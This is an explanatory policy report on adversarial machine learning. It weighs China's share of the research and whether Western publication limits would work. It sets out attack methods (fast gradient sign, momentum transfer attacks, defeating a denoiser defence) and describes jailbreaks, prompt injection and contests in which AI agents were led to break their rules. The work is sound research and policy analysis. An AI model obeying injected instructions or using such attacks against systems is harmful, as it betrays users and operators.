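# China's share of adversarial machine learning research and whether restricting Western publication alone would work

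## What is adversarial machine learning, and why might a government restrict it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Because these systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, they can be manipulated in ways that ordinary software cannot. An attacker can corrupt the data from which a model learns, extract private training data from a finished model, or give the model an input designed to make it fail. Defences are mostly developed by trial and error, and engineers adopt most of them because they appear to work. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the United States standards agency NIST, that the widely used algorithms lack security proofs of the kind cryptographers rely on.

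Researchers in China publish more on adversarial machine learning than those in any other country, according to ETO's *adversarial machine learning*, a statistics page from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. This is the basis for arguing that China would lose nothing it could not produce itself if the United States or its allies stopped publishing such research. The strength of that argument depends a good deal on what the research consists of.

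### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers fooled simple spam filters with such inputs in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when they found the same weakness in image-recognition networks. They made barely visible changes to several unrelated photographs that a network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich".

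Their search for the right changes was slow. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a method that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x_adv is the altered one. J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Training a model means adjusting its inner values to lower the loss. The gradient ∇J lists, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel grew brighter. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. The attacker adjusts the image instead of the model, moving every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss.

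The example below shows the arithmetic for four pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255 and ε set to 2. The gradients are invented and given in units of one hundred-thousandth.

| Old value | Gradient | Sign | New value | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +3 | + | 122 | 6 |
| 64 | −1 | − | 62 | 2 |
| 200 | −4 | − | 198 | 8 |
| 254 | +2 | + | 255 | 2 |

The last pixel should have gone to 256, but an 8-bit image can't store a value above 255, so the attacker clips it to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) includes this step in its account of the method. Together the four changes raise the loss by only 0.00018. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If their gradients average 2.5 units, as in the table, changing every value by at most two steps out of 255 raises the loss by 2 × 0.000025 × 150,528, or about 7.5. If the model began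 with a confident correct answer, its loss is now about 7.5, which under the usual loss function means it gives the right label a probability of about one in 1,800.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this adding-up explains the whole phenomenon. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n, so the shift grows with the number of inputs while the change to each one stays tiny. Neural networks are not linear, but the three argued that they behave linearly enough for the sum to be a fair guide. Random noise has much less effect because the shifts it causes mostly cancel out. In the example above, noise of the same size would typically move the loss by about 0.02. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still got half of a set of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but got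 none right under much fainter changes designed for that network.

The field's best-known picture, reproduced in later surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a panda that a network labels a gibbon after a change no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. With a larger ε, Goodfellow and colleagues made one digit-reading network fail on 89.4% of altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This single-step method is crude, though. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change, and that taking several smaller steps works better. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the single step produced error rates of only about 63–69% in earlier experiments cited by *Threat of Adversarial Attacks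 on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

### What attackers want and what they know

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The formula for a targeted attack is only slightly different. The attacker computes the loss for the wanted label and subtracts the sign of its gradient from the picture, which makes the model more likely to choose that label.

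The gradient in the formula comes from the model's inner values. An attack made with full knowledge of those values is a white-box attack, and one made without it is a black-box attack. There are also intermediate cases, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, also distinguish black-box attackers who can send the model test inputs and see its answers from those who cannot.

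An attacker without direct access to a model can still try to attack it by building a stand-in, attacking that, and using the same attack on the target. This can work because of transferability, the tendency of an attack built on one model to work on another. Szegedy's group found it between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. The success rate varies widely. Among six small models in their experiments, examples built for one fooled another between 2% and 87% of the time, and Kurakin and colleagues give a range from a few percent to almost 100%. Open-weight models, whose trained values anyone can download and study, make ready stand-ins. This matters a lot to a government worried about a rival, because the rival can study how to break a model without stealing it.

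Language models brought new forms of attack. One is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. People find some jailbreaks themselves, such as a role-play or an odd phrasing that the safety training did not cover. Others come from an automated search much like the one for images, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some jailbreaks found this way on open-weight models also work on closed commercial ones.

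Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as text. In the direct form, a user types something that overrides the instructions of the company running the service. In the indirect form, a third party hides instructions in a web page or document that the model later reads. The victim is then often the user, whose assistant may leak private information or do what the hidden instructions say.

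Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone is trying to make it fail. A claim of robustness is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. Greater robustness also usually means worse performance elsewhere. For example, the models that best resist altered images tend to do worse on ordinary ones.

### Why one finding serves both sides

Publishing an attack shows a system's owner what to repair, but it also shows everyone else where the system is weak. The 2014 paper illustrates the benign use. It described the flaw as an opportunity to fix it, and reported that training a network on correctly labelled altered images cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The repair was partial, and the retrained network was still highly confident in its remaining errors. This technique, called adversarial training, is still one of the few defences that Vassilev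 and colleagues regard as promising.

Defenders also need other people to attack a defence to find out whether it works. For years, defences have passed their designers' own tests and then failed against somebody else's attack. One team got past 13 such defences, and another bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs. Designers can only test against attacks they have thought of, which is why Kurakin and colleagues set independent teams against one another.

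Existing techniques are enough for hostile use. Researchers have shown that altered images can make a self-driving car swerve into the oncoming lane, and that a printed pair of glasses frames can defeat face recognition. A military that relies on image recognition to sort vehicles or read satellite pictures is vulnerable in the same way. NSCAI's *Defending America in the AI Era*, from a commission that advised the United States government on AI and national security, lists "adversarial AI" among five AI threats that rivals were already using against the country or soon would. CSET's *Hacking AI*, a primer from a Georgetown University think tank, also raises the possibility of American attacks on adversaries' systems, which might discourage them from fielding some AI weapons. But it concludes that the benefits of offensive use often do not outweigh the drawbacks, which include the risk of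 alienating the researchers who build the technology.

It is less clear how much real attackers use the research literature. In the second half of 2020, the face-recognition service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. Researchers who examined 100 adversarial examples that had reached a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages found simple cropping, masking and blurring, but no sign of the optimisation methods common in the literature. A state with years to study a particular weapon system might want more sophisticated methods, so the evidence about fraudsters does not settle how much states would use the research.

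Research on defences also has two uses. RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a nuclear example. The United States shared the locks that prevent unauthorised launch with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, because officials feared the locks would make Pakistan confident enough in its control to keep its weapons at higher readiness. China might likewise put AI into military systems sooner if the AI were more robust. This would make China a stronger competitor, or cause accidents if the systems were safer but still unreliable.

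A government could have several reasons to restrict this research, and they do not all apply to the same papers. It might want to keep a rival from learning how to attack its systems. It might want to save an attack for its own use, and publication would then do harm by prompting the rival to fix the flaw. Or it might not want to help the rival build more robust systems at all. China has also considered restrictions. Its ministries proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, as *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reported.

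### The argument that restriction by one side is futile

A unilateral restriction is a limit on publishing or sharing that one country, or a few allies, impose without the rival or other producers joining. Applied to adversarial machine learning, with the United States or the West withholding and China as the rival, the case against it runs like this:

1. China already produces this research at scale and at a high level.
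2. Chinese researchers would soon find for themselves whatever the West withheld.
3. Withholding therefore denies China little.
4. Withholding has costs for the side that does it.

Therefore, restriction by one side is futile.

The argument depends heavily on the word "soon" in premise 2. In a commentary, RAND considers nearly the same reasoning about AI safety research in general: China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most of what American ones do, so hoarding may only delay them. RAND grants that there is truth in this but replies that a lead of even a few months could still be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. The two positions differ on lead time, meaning how long a country that withholds a result has it before its rival does.

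Premise 1 is about both quantity and quality. Paper counts help measure quantity, but judging quality requires looking at citations, competitions in which teams attack each other's systems, and who invented the methods everyone else now uses. Not everyone would accept the premise. In January 2025, RAND treated it as clear that the United States leads China in technical AI safety, though that is a wider field than adversarial machine learning.

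Premise 2 is harder to test because Chinese researchers can read Western papers as soon as they appear, so their present output does not directly show what they would find without them. The nearest evidence is independent discovery, in which a second group finds a result without having learned it from the first. In a famous case from 2013, Szegedy's group and another led by Battista Biggio separately arrived at the use of gradients to construct adversarial examples. A record of how often Chinese and Western groups make the same discovery independently, and how many months apart, would be better evidence. The likelihood of independent discovery also depends on the kind of result. Anyone with a computer and an open-weight model can look for a general method, whereas a fault in one closed system may be visible only to people with access to it.

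Premise 3 requires evidence about both how long a delay would last and how useful it would be. Six months is ample if the owner of a faulty system can repair it in one month, but of little use if the system will stay in service unrepaired for ten years. Export-control officials consider a related question called foreign availability, which is whether a controlled item can be obtained abroad in comparable quality. If researchers in third countries publish the same results, China does not need to rediscover them. Past attempts by one country to restrict similar knowledge are also relevant because they show how long such leads have lasted.

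Premise 4 needs evidence about what openness currently provides, such as outside attacks that expose weak defences, and about what happened to research under earlier controls. But showing harm would not be enough to show that a restriction is futile, because it could gain a few useful months and still do more harm than good. The claim of futility therefore depends on premise 3.

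## How much of the research comes from China?

Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at Chinese institutions wrote or co-wrote 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning, by ETO's count, or 27% of a world total of about 33,000. Researchers at American institutions wrote or co-wrote 6,064, or 18%. These figures support the claim that China produces this research at scale. The quality of the work is harder to judge, because most of the evidence consists of citations by later articles, and which country leads depends on how those citations are counted.

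### Articles and citations

ETO's figures for six of the largest producers are as follows.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per article | Articles in the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 105% | 25.9 | 1,084 |
| United States | 6,064 | −9% | 43.3 | 854 |
| India | 3,848 | 395% | 11.7 | 181 |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 23% | 35.0 | 218 |
| Australia | 1,013 | 89% | 39.8 | 201 |
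| Singapore | 641 | 119% | 44.9 | 139 |

China's lead is recent. If output in both countries changed at a steady pace, China published slightly fewer articles in 2019, about 980 against 1,060, but about twice as many by the end of the period, about 2,000 against 960. These are rough estimates, partly because the latest two years of data may be incomplete, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the underlying database.

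The last column covers top-cited articles, which ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac defines as the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations. Chinese institutions contributed to 32% of these and American ones to 26%. China's lead here is smaller than its lead in total output, and 14% of American articles were top-cited, compared with 12% of Chinese ones. In cybersecurity as a whole, China had more articles in 2017–2022, but Americans contributed to 31% of the top-cited ones and Chinese researchers to 25%, according to ETO's *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*.

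The United States also leads in total citations for adversarial machine learning. Multiplying each country's number of articles by its citations per article gives about 263,000 citations for the United States and 233,000 for China, so the United States has 13% more citations with a third fewer articles. Its lead appears to come from the most-cited tenth of articles, which average 226.4 citations each for the United States and 129.2 for China.

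| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to all articles | 233,000 | 263,000 |
| Citations to the most-cited tenth | 140,000 | 193,000 |
| Citations to the rest | 93,000 | 69,000 |
| Citations per article among the rest | 11.7 | 13.3 |

Outside the most-cited tenth of articles, China has more total citations than the United States and nearly as many per article. The American advantage is almost entirely in the top tenth, and a few famous papers could account for most of it. For example, if 20 American articles had 4,000 citations each, removing them would cut the American average in the top tenth from 226 to about 136, close to the Chinese figure. Papers cited that often tend to introduce a method or test that others then use, so the gap may partly reflect which country's researchers introduce new methods and which extend existing ones, but citation totals are not enough to establish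 this.

The averages also put China at a slight disadvantage, because articles collect citations over time and Chinese articles tend to be newer. On the steady-pace assumption, 60% of Chinese articles date from 2022 or later, compared with 49% of American ones. The top-cited list avoids this problem because ETO compares articles only with others from the same year.

ETO counts a paper with authors in both China and the United States once for each country, so some of these articles appear in both totals. This double counting can't explain China's lead in articles or the American lead in total citations, because a joint paper adds the same amount to both sides, but it makes the two countries look more separate than they are. In AI research generally, CSET found that Chinese-American collaborations made up 24% of both countries' highly cited publications in 2019. That share may well be lower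 now, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a split in international AI collaboration since 2022.

The same figures show the most that a restriction could remove from the open literature. If every American institution stopped publishing, at most 18% of the articles and 26% of the most-cited ones would be affected. Adding Britain, Australia, Germany and Canada raises these limits to about 31% and 45%, though the true shares would be lower because some articles have authors in several of these countries and are counted more than once. More than half of the most-cited articles would still appear, although they might not include the few papers that matter most.

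### Universities and companies

Nine of the ten institutions with the most articles are Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, leads with 545, followed by Tsinghua University with 384, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 355, Zhejiang University with 341 and Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 285. The exception, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is sixth with 282. Xidian University, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, Peking University and Wuhan University complete the list.

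Nine of the top ten institutions are still Chinese when only the most-cited tenth of articles is counted, though Tsinghua moves ahead of the Academy by 89 articles to 88. The expertise is therefore spread over many strong groups, so losing any one would matter little. Some of it may also be close to people who would use it, since ETO notes that CSET researchers have described apparent ties between Xidian and Chinese hacking groups.

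American companies do better than American universities in these rankings. Microsoft has the most articles of any firm, with 140, followed by Tencent (128), Alibaba (125), IBM (120) and Google (109). Baidu has 52 and Amazon 50. Huawei, the State Grid Corporation of China and Nvidia make up the rest of the top ten. The five American firms have 451 articles in total and the five Chinese firms have 385. The American firms' articles average about 90 citations, compared with 59 for the Chinese firms' articles.

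But firms produce only a small part of the published research in either country. Even without adjusting for joint papers, the five American companies account for about 7% of American articles and the five Chinese companies for about 4% of Chinese articles. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, although they develop some of the most capable language models. One possible reason, suggested by ETO's article on cybersecurity, is that companies keep security work private or publish it on their own websites, which ETO's database does not cover.

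### A second count

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, tracks research in dozens of technologies, including what it calls adversarial AI. It ranks countries by their share of high-impact papers, meaning the most-cited 10% from each year. For 2018–2022, ASPI's *AUKUS RELEVANT TECHNOLOGIES* puts China's share at 30.9% and the United States' at 25.1%. The three members of the AUKUS security partnership, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, had a combined share of 33.7%.

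ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a field. A medium rating requires the leading country to have at least five of the top ten institutions and at least twice the high-impact output of its nearest competitor. The University of California ranked first, but China had seven of the top ten institutions. China's high-impact output was only 1.23 times that of the United States, so ASPI rated the risk low.

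A year later, *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024) put China at 31.1% and the United States at 19.5% for 2019–2023. The next two countries had 5.5% and 5.1%, so the AUKUS partners could have had at most 30.1% together and no longer had a joint lead. The American share had fallen by more than five percentage points, although the two periods share four of their five years. Changing a single year is unlikely to explain so large a fall, and some of it probably comes from the researchers' revision of their search terms between the two reports.

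They also began counting Berkeley, Los Angeles and the other University of California campuses separately, but kept the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a single entry, even though it may be the largest science and technology institution in the world. Tsinghua came first in their ranking for 2003–2023. Rankings of leading institutions therefore depend partly on which organizations the compilers combine.

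These percentages are based on few papers. Wong Leung and her co-authors found 8,409 papers on adversarial AI over 21 years, of which 977 counted as high-impact. China's 31.1% is therefore at most about 300 papers, and the American 19.5% at most about 190. China overtook the United States in 2019 according to their table, but in the 2020s according to their summary, and with so few papers a year either could be right.

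By this measure, China's lead over the United States is smaller in adversarial AI than in machine learning as a whole. The same researchers attributed 36.5% of high-impact machine learning papers to China and 15.4% to the United States, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. In adversarial AI the ratio was 1.6 to 1.

More recent percentages are not public because ASPI now shows results for individual technologies only to premium users. China led in 66 of 74 technologies in 2020–2024, according to *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on the institute's commentary site, The Strategist. It led in 69 in 2021–2025, according to the site's 2026 article of the same title. The whole increase comes from newly added technologies and a few named changes of leader. Adversarial AI is not among those changes, so China almost certainly still leads in it.

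According to the 2026 summary, China also has a high monopoly risk rating in four AI technologies. Machine learning and advanced data analytics were added that year. The other two appear to be computer vision and generative AI, which received the rating in 2025, which would leave out adversarial AI. A high rating requires about three times the nearest competitor's output and eight of the top ten institutions, so China had apparently missed at least one of those thresholds in adversarial AI as of 2025.

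### What moves the numbers

ETO found about four times as many articles in six years as ASPI did in 21. One reason is that ASPI searches Web of Science, a selective database of journals and conferences, while ETO combines five sources that include preprints (papers posted online before peer review). Another is that the field has no agreed boundary. ETO assigns articles to research topics with a model that compares each article's text with Wikipedia's description of the topic. The model works well on average but sometimes misplaces articles.

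Papers on generative adversarial networks are the most likely source of error. In these systems, one neural network produces images, for example, while another is trained to tell them from real ones, and the competition improves both. Despite the name, most research on them has nothing to do with attacking anyone's system. ETO's list of companies contains a hint that some of these papers were included. Nvidia's 32 articles average 239 citations, far more than any other firm's, and Nvidia is well known for image generators of this type. The definition in ASPI's *List of Technologies* covers attacks on AI systems and defences for them, without mentioning these networks. But ASPI keeps its search terms secret to prevent manipulation of the rankings, so outsiders can't check how well they match the definition. It is unclear which country would lose more if the misplaced papers were removed.

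The two trackers also divide credit for joint papers differently. If three authors at Tsinghua and two at Berkeley write a paper together, ETO adds one article to China's total and one to the American total. ASPI gives each author a fifth of the credit, so China gets 0.6 of a paper and the United States 0.4. If an author lists two institutions, ASPI splits that author's fifth between them. ETO's method measures how much of the literature a country helped produce, and favours countries that collaborate a lot. ASPI's is better for comparing how much work each country contributes. China leads under both methods, so its lead does not depend on how joint papers are counted.

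ETO and ASPI probably both undercount Chinese research because their coverage of Chinese-language papers is limited. ETO has lost access to much of the Chinese-language data and leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. Chinese-language papers make up less than 1% of ASPI's collection. The missing papers would add more to China's research volume than to its international influence.

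Both trackers count research by where its authors work, not by their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts toward American output. This is a reasonable way to measure what a country's institutions can produce, but it doesn't show where researchers trained. Across the 23 technologies in ASPI's AUKUS study, 14.2% of researchers in China who wrote high-impact papers had done postgraduate training in one of the three AUKUS countries. The study gives no separate figure for adversarial AI.

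Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of world influence, because researchers often cite people they know or work near. In data ending in 2019, CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI publications received only 35% of their citations from outside China, and that American publications had more international citations. A large research community can lift its own papers into the top tenth, so China's 1,084 top-cited articles may somewhat overstate its influence worldwide. However, the futility argument depends only on China being able to do the work itself, and a large domestic community whose members build on one another's papers is some evidence that it can.

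Raw counts have a different weakness because they reward researchers for splitting their work into many small papers. As Wong Leung and colleagues point out, academics are expected to publish several papers a year to advance their careers, and not all of those papers represent useful progress. ASPI therefore counts only the most-cited tenth of papers, but ETO's total of 8,984 Chinese articles has no such filter.

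### Research that stays private

Neither tracker includes classified or otherwise unreleased research. ETO says it cannot know how much of this work exists, and warns against using its figures alone to decide which country is ahead. Contests in which teams attack the same systems provide a separate check on skill, but they too reveal only what participants are willing to show.

Some of the apparent American decline may reflect research moving out of public view. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) attributes part of the falling American share of AI publications to researchers leaving universities for company laboratories, whose results are less likely to reach the databases. If this also happened in adversarial machine learning, American research could have held steady or even grown while the number of American articles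 fell 9%.

Chinese companies and military laboratories presumably keep results to themselves as well. This weakens the case for restriction, because China may already have what the West would withhold. Unpublished American work strengthens the case somewhat, since Chinese researchers who have matched the published literature may not have matched the rest.

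## What do Chinese wins in international attack competitions show?

Contests test skill more directly than citation counts do, because every team works under the same rules. The best-known Chinese success came in 2017, when a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three tracks of a contest organised by Google Brain, an AI research group. This is good evidence that at least one Chinese group was among the best in the world, but much weaker evidence that the group could have fooled a well-guarded system it knew nothing about.

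### The 2017 contest

The contest ran from July to October 2017 as part of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. In the final round, teams competed with 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who include the organisers and several leading contestants.

Entrants submitted their attacks and defences as programs. The organisers ran each attack on 5,000 secret photographs, then ran every defence on the altered images. For each batch of 100 photographs, they randomly chose whether an attack could change a pixel by up to 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. An attack scored a point each time it made a defence give a wrong label or, in the targeted track, the label the organisers had picked. A defence scored a point for each correct label. The contest was strictly black-box, meaning attackers could not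 even send test images to the defences.

| Track | Tsinghua's score | Runner-up | Organisers' best example entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 78.2% | 77.7% | 34.6% |
| Targeted attack | 40.2% | 36.9% | 20.0% |
| Defence | 95.3% | 92.4% | 77.3% |

Tsinghua easily beat the organisers' example attacks, but its lead in non-targeted attack was only 2,514 points out of a possible 525,000. A different scoring rule could have changed the order. Tsinghua's attack succeeded on 13.6% of images against the defence that resisted it best, while the attack by the runner-up, Sangxia Huang of Sony's mobile division in Sweden, succeeded on at least 34.1% against every defence. One unofficial ranking gave first place to the fourth-placed team, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, apparently because its attack worked well against strong defences.

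### How the winning attack worked

Repeating the fast gradient sign method in smaller steps, with a fresh gradient each time, almost always fools the model on which the attacker builds the attack. But the result often works less well on other models, because the steps exploit peculiarities of that one model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, solved much of this problem with momentum, a standard technique for training neural networks. Their attack keeps a running total of the gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

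g_new = μ · g_old + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁

x_new = x_old + α · sign(g_new)

The running total g starts at zero for every pixel. ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and dividing by it stops a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total to keep, and α is the size of each step. In the non-targeted track, the team took ten steps and set μ to 1, which keeps all of the old total.

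Suppose that one pixel's gradients over three steps, after the division, are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2.

| Step | Gradient | Plain attack | Running total | Attack with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | up | +0.3 | up |
| 2 | −0.1 | down | +0.2 | up |
| 3 | +0.2 | up | +0.4 | up |

If the attacker can change the pixel by 16 levels over ten steps, each step is 1.6 levels. After three steps, the plain attack has brightened the pixel by 1.6 levels and the attack with momentum has brightened it by 4.8. The single negative gradient may reflect a quirk of the stand-in model, and momentum keeps that gradient from reversing the change.

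Momentum made the attacks much more transferable. Dong and colleagues built attacks on one image classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on another, Inception v4. Attacks built in one large step fooled the second model on 28.2% of images, those built in ten steps without momentum on 22.8%, and those built in ten steps with momentum on 48.8%.

The team also attacked several models together by averaging the scores the models gave each label before computing the gradient. A change that fools several models is more likely to exploit a weakness that other models share. In tests using three models to attack a fourth, steps without momentum succeeded on 43.5–72.1% of images, depending on the target, and adding momentum raised this to 69.6–87.9%. The attack was less successful against models hardened by adversarial training, fooling them only 23.3–40.3% of the time even when it used six other models.

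### Why the winning defence later failed

Tsinghua's defence used a denoiser, a second network trained to remove an attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) describe first training a denoiser to match the original photograph pixel by pixel. It removed much of the noise, but the classifier amplified the small remainder at each layer until it misclassified the image.

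They therefore trained the denoiser to minimise ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖, where x is the original image, x̂ is the cleaned image and f is the classifier's response in one of its last layers. The cleaned image then only had to produce a similar response to the original, even if its pixels differed. In a black-box test with pixel changes of up to 16 levels, the classifier correctly labelled 41.0% of images without a defence, 55.7% with the pixel denoiser and 72.2% with the new one. The new denoiser's images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones, because it added changes that helped the classifier.

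None of the attackers in the contest knew about the denoiser. An attacker who does know can treat the denoiser and the classifier as one network and compute the gradient through both. Athalye and Carlini (2018) did this with an existing, unmodified attack in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. With pixel changes of at most 4 levels, they cut the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% and could make it output any wrong label they chose, every time. Liao and colleagues had called the defence robust to white-box attacks, but conceded in a footnote that the attackers in their tests were unaware of it.

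Even in the black-box setting, the denoiser was less secure than its average accuracy of 95.3% suggests. One of the contest's attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%, while the defence in 24th place never fell below 53.6%. A real attacker needs only one method that works, so worst-case accuracy is often a better measure of security than the average. Still, *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper by the winners of a later contest, took Tsinghua's result as evidence that the denoiser resisted existing transfer attacks. Keeping a defence's design private may therefore provide some protection, but relying on that secrecy is risky.

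### Contests in 2018

Tsinghua stayed near the top in 2018 but won only one of the eight events below. GeekPwn, a hacking contest based in China, held a three-track online competition and live finals in Las Vegas and Shanghai. NeurIPS held the Adversarial Vision Challenge.

| Event | Winner | Tsinghua's best place |
|---|---|---|
| GeekPwn online, non-targeted attack | Team with members from Borealis AI and UCLA | 3rd |
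| GeekPwn online, targeted attack | Same team | 2nd |
| GeekPwn online, defence | Facebook and Johns Hopkins University | 2nd |
| GeekPwn live, Las Vegas | Tsinghua | 1st |
| GeekPwn live, Shanghai | Facebook and Johns Hopkins University | 3rd |
| NeurIPS, untargeted attack | ÉTS Montréal | 2nd |
| NeurIPS, targeted attack | Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University | Below 3rd |
| NeurIPS, defence | Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University | 2nd |

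The online and Shanghai results come from an announcement by GeekPwn (2018). The source for Las Vegas is weaker, a machine-translated article on an Alibaba Cloud website.

The NeurIPS contest was a harder test of defences than the one in 2017. Attackers could send a defence up to 1,000 test images for each photograph and see how it labelled them, which let them adapt to that defence. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020) that resisting the all-purpose attacks of 2017 is much simpler. Tsinghua's second place in defence is therefore arguably better evidence of defensive skill than its earlier win, which went to a different team at the university.

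In the GeekPwn defence track, the Facebook and Johns Hopkins team beat Tsinghua by a wide margin, according to *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020). The winners also used denoising, but built it into the classifier's inner layers and combined it with adversarial training. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), they tested the design against white-box attackers who could compute gradients through the denoising layers, the method Athalye and Carlini had used to defeat Tsinghua's denoiser.

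### Contests run by Chinese institutions

By 2021 Chinese institutions were running major contests themselves. Alibaba and Tsinghua launched a white-box contest at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, according to *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). In another contest that year, they let attackers change images by any amount, as long as people could still recognise the object. The finalists' programs altered 5,000 private images, and human judges scored the results for meaning and quality.

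About 100 teams took part in this second contest. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) report in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that the winning team had two members from Peking University and one from the University of Waterloo in Canada. Its attack combined momentum with two later techniques. A team mostly from Tsinghua University came second, and a team from the Chinese military's Army Engineering University came fifth.

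These results show less about China's standing in the world, because a contest on a Chinese platform probably attracted mostly Chinese teams. But they show that expertise had spread well beyond one laboratory. The fifth place also shows directly that researchers at a Chinese military university can carry out such attacks competently, which matters more to a Western government than the ranking.

### Contests on language models

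There is much less evidence about how well Chinese teams attack language models. Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs the largest public contests with the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one contest in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use tools such as email) to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The 22 models came from eight companies, none of them Chinese, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

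A later contest on indirect prompt injection did include models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants and 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan held this contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and a larger one followed, with prizes for attacks on commercial agents, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

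The organisers mainly analyse their results by model and type of attack, which does not show how entrants from China performed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which competitors did not represent countries. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes two events that were not international contests of attacking skill. NIST, the American standards agency, opened one to residents of the United States, and Singapore used the other to test models for bias across nine countries. The lack of well-known Chinese winners is therefore not a sign that Chinese researchers are weak in this area.

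Gray Swan's contests also show that some Western researchers already withhold attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the successful attacks, about 1% of the total. All 95 worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, and none worked on a closed model. Participating developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and only British and American government institutes received the full set. A rival without that set has to find its own working attacks on closed models. However, the people who devised the attacks still know them, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed collections of attacks go out of date quickly, so any lead may be short.

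### What a win proves

Winning in 2017 required skill. More than 100 teams had the same time limits and example programs, and none had access to the final images. The organisers were American, so home advantage can't explain the result. Together with the near misses of 2018, the 2017 result supports the claim that China produces high-quality work as well as a large amount of it.

The early results come from a small group, though. Yinpeng Dong was on Tsinghua's winning team in 2017 and its GeekPwn team in 2018, was one of the pair that came second in untargeted attack at NeurIPS, and co-wrote the report on the 2021 contest. American companies also contributed to the momentum paper. One of its authors worked at Intel's laboratory in China, and Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and Nvidia helped fund it.

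The winners would also probably have done worse against an unfamiliar system. Attackers in 2017 could not see the defences, but they could guess what many of them contained and practise on those parts. The organisers' best example defence was a hardened classifier from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), whose models were publicly available. Tsinghua used this classifier as one of the eight stand-ins for its non-targeted attack. The runner-up in the defence track built its entry on the same classifier, and Tsinghua's own defence included it.

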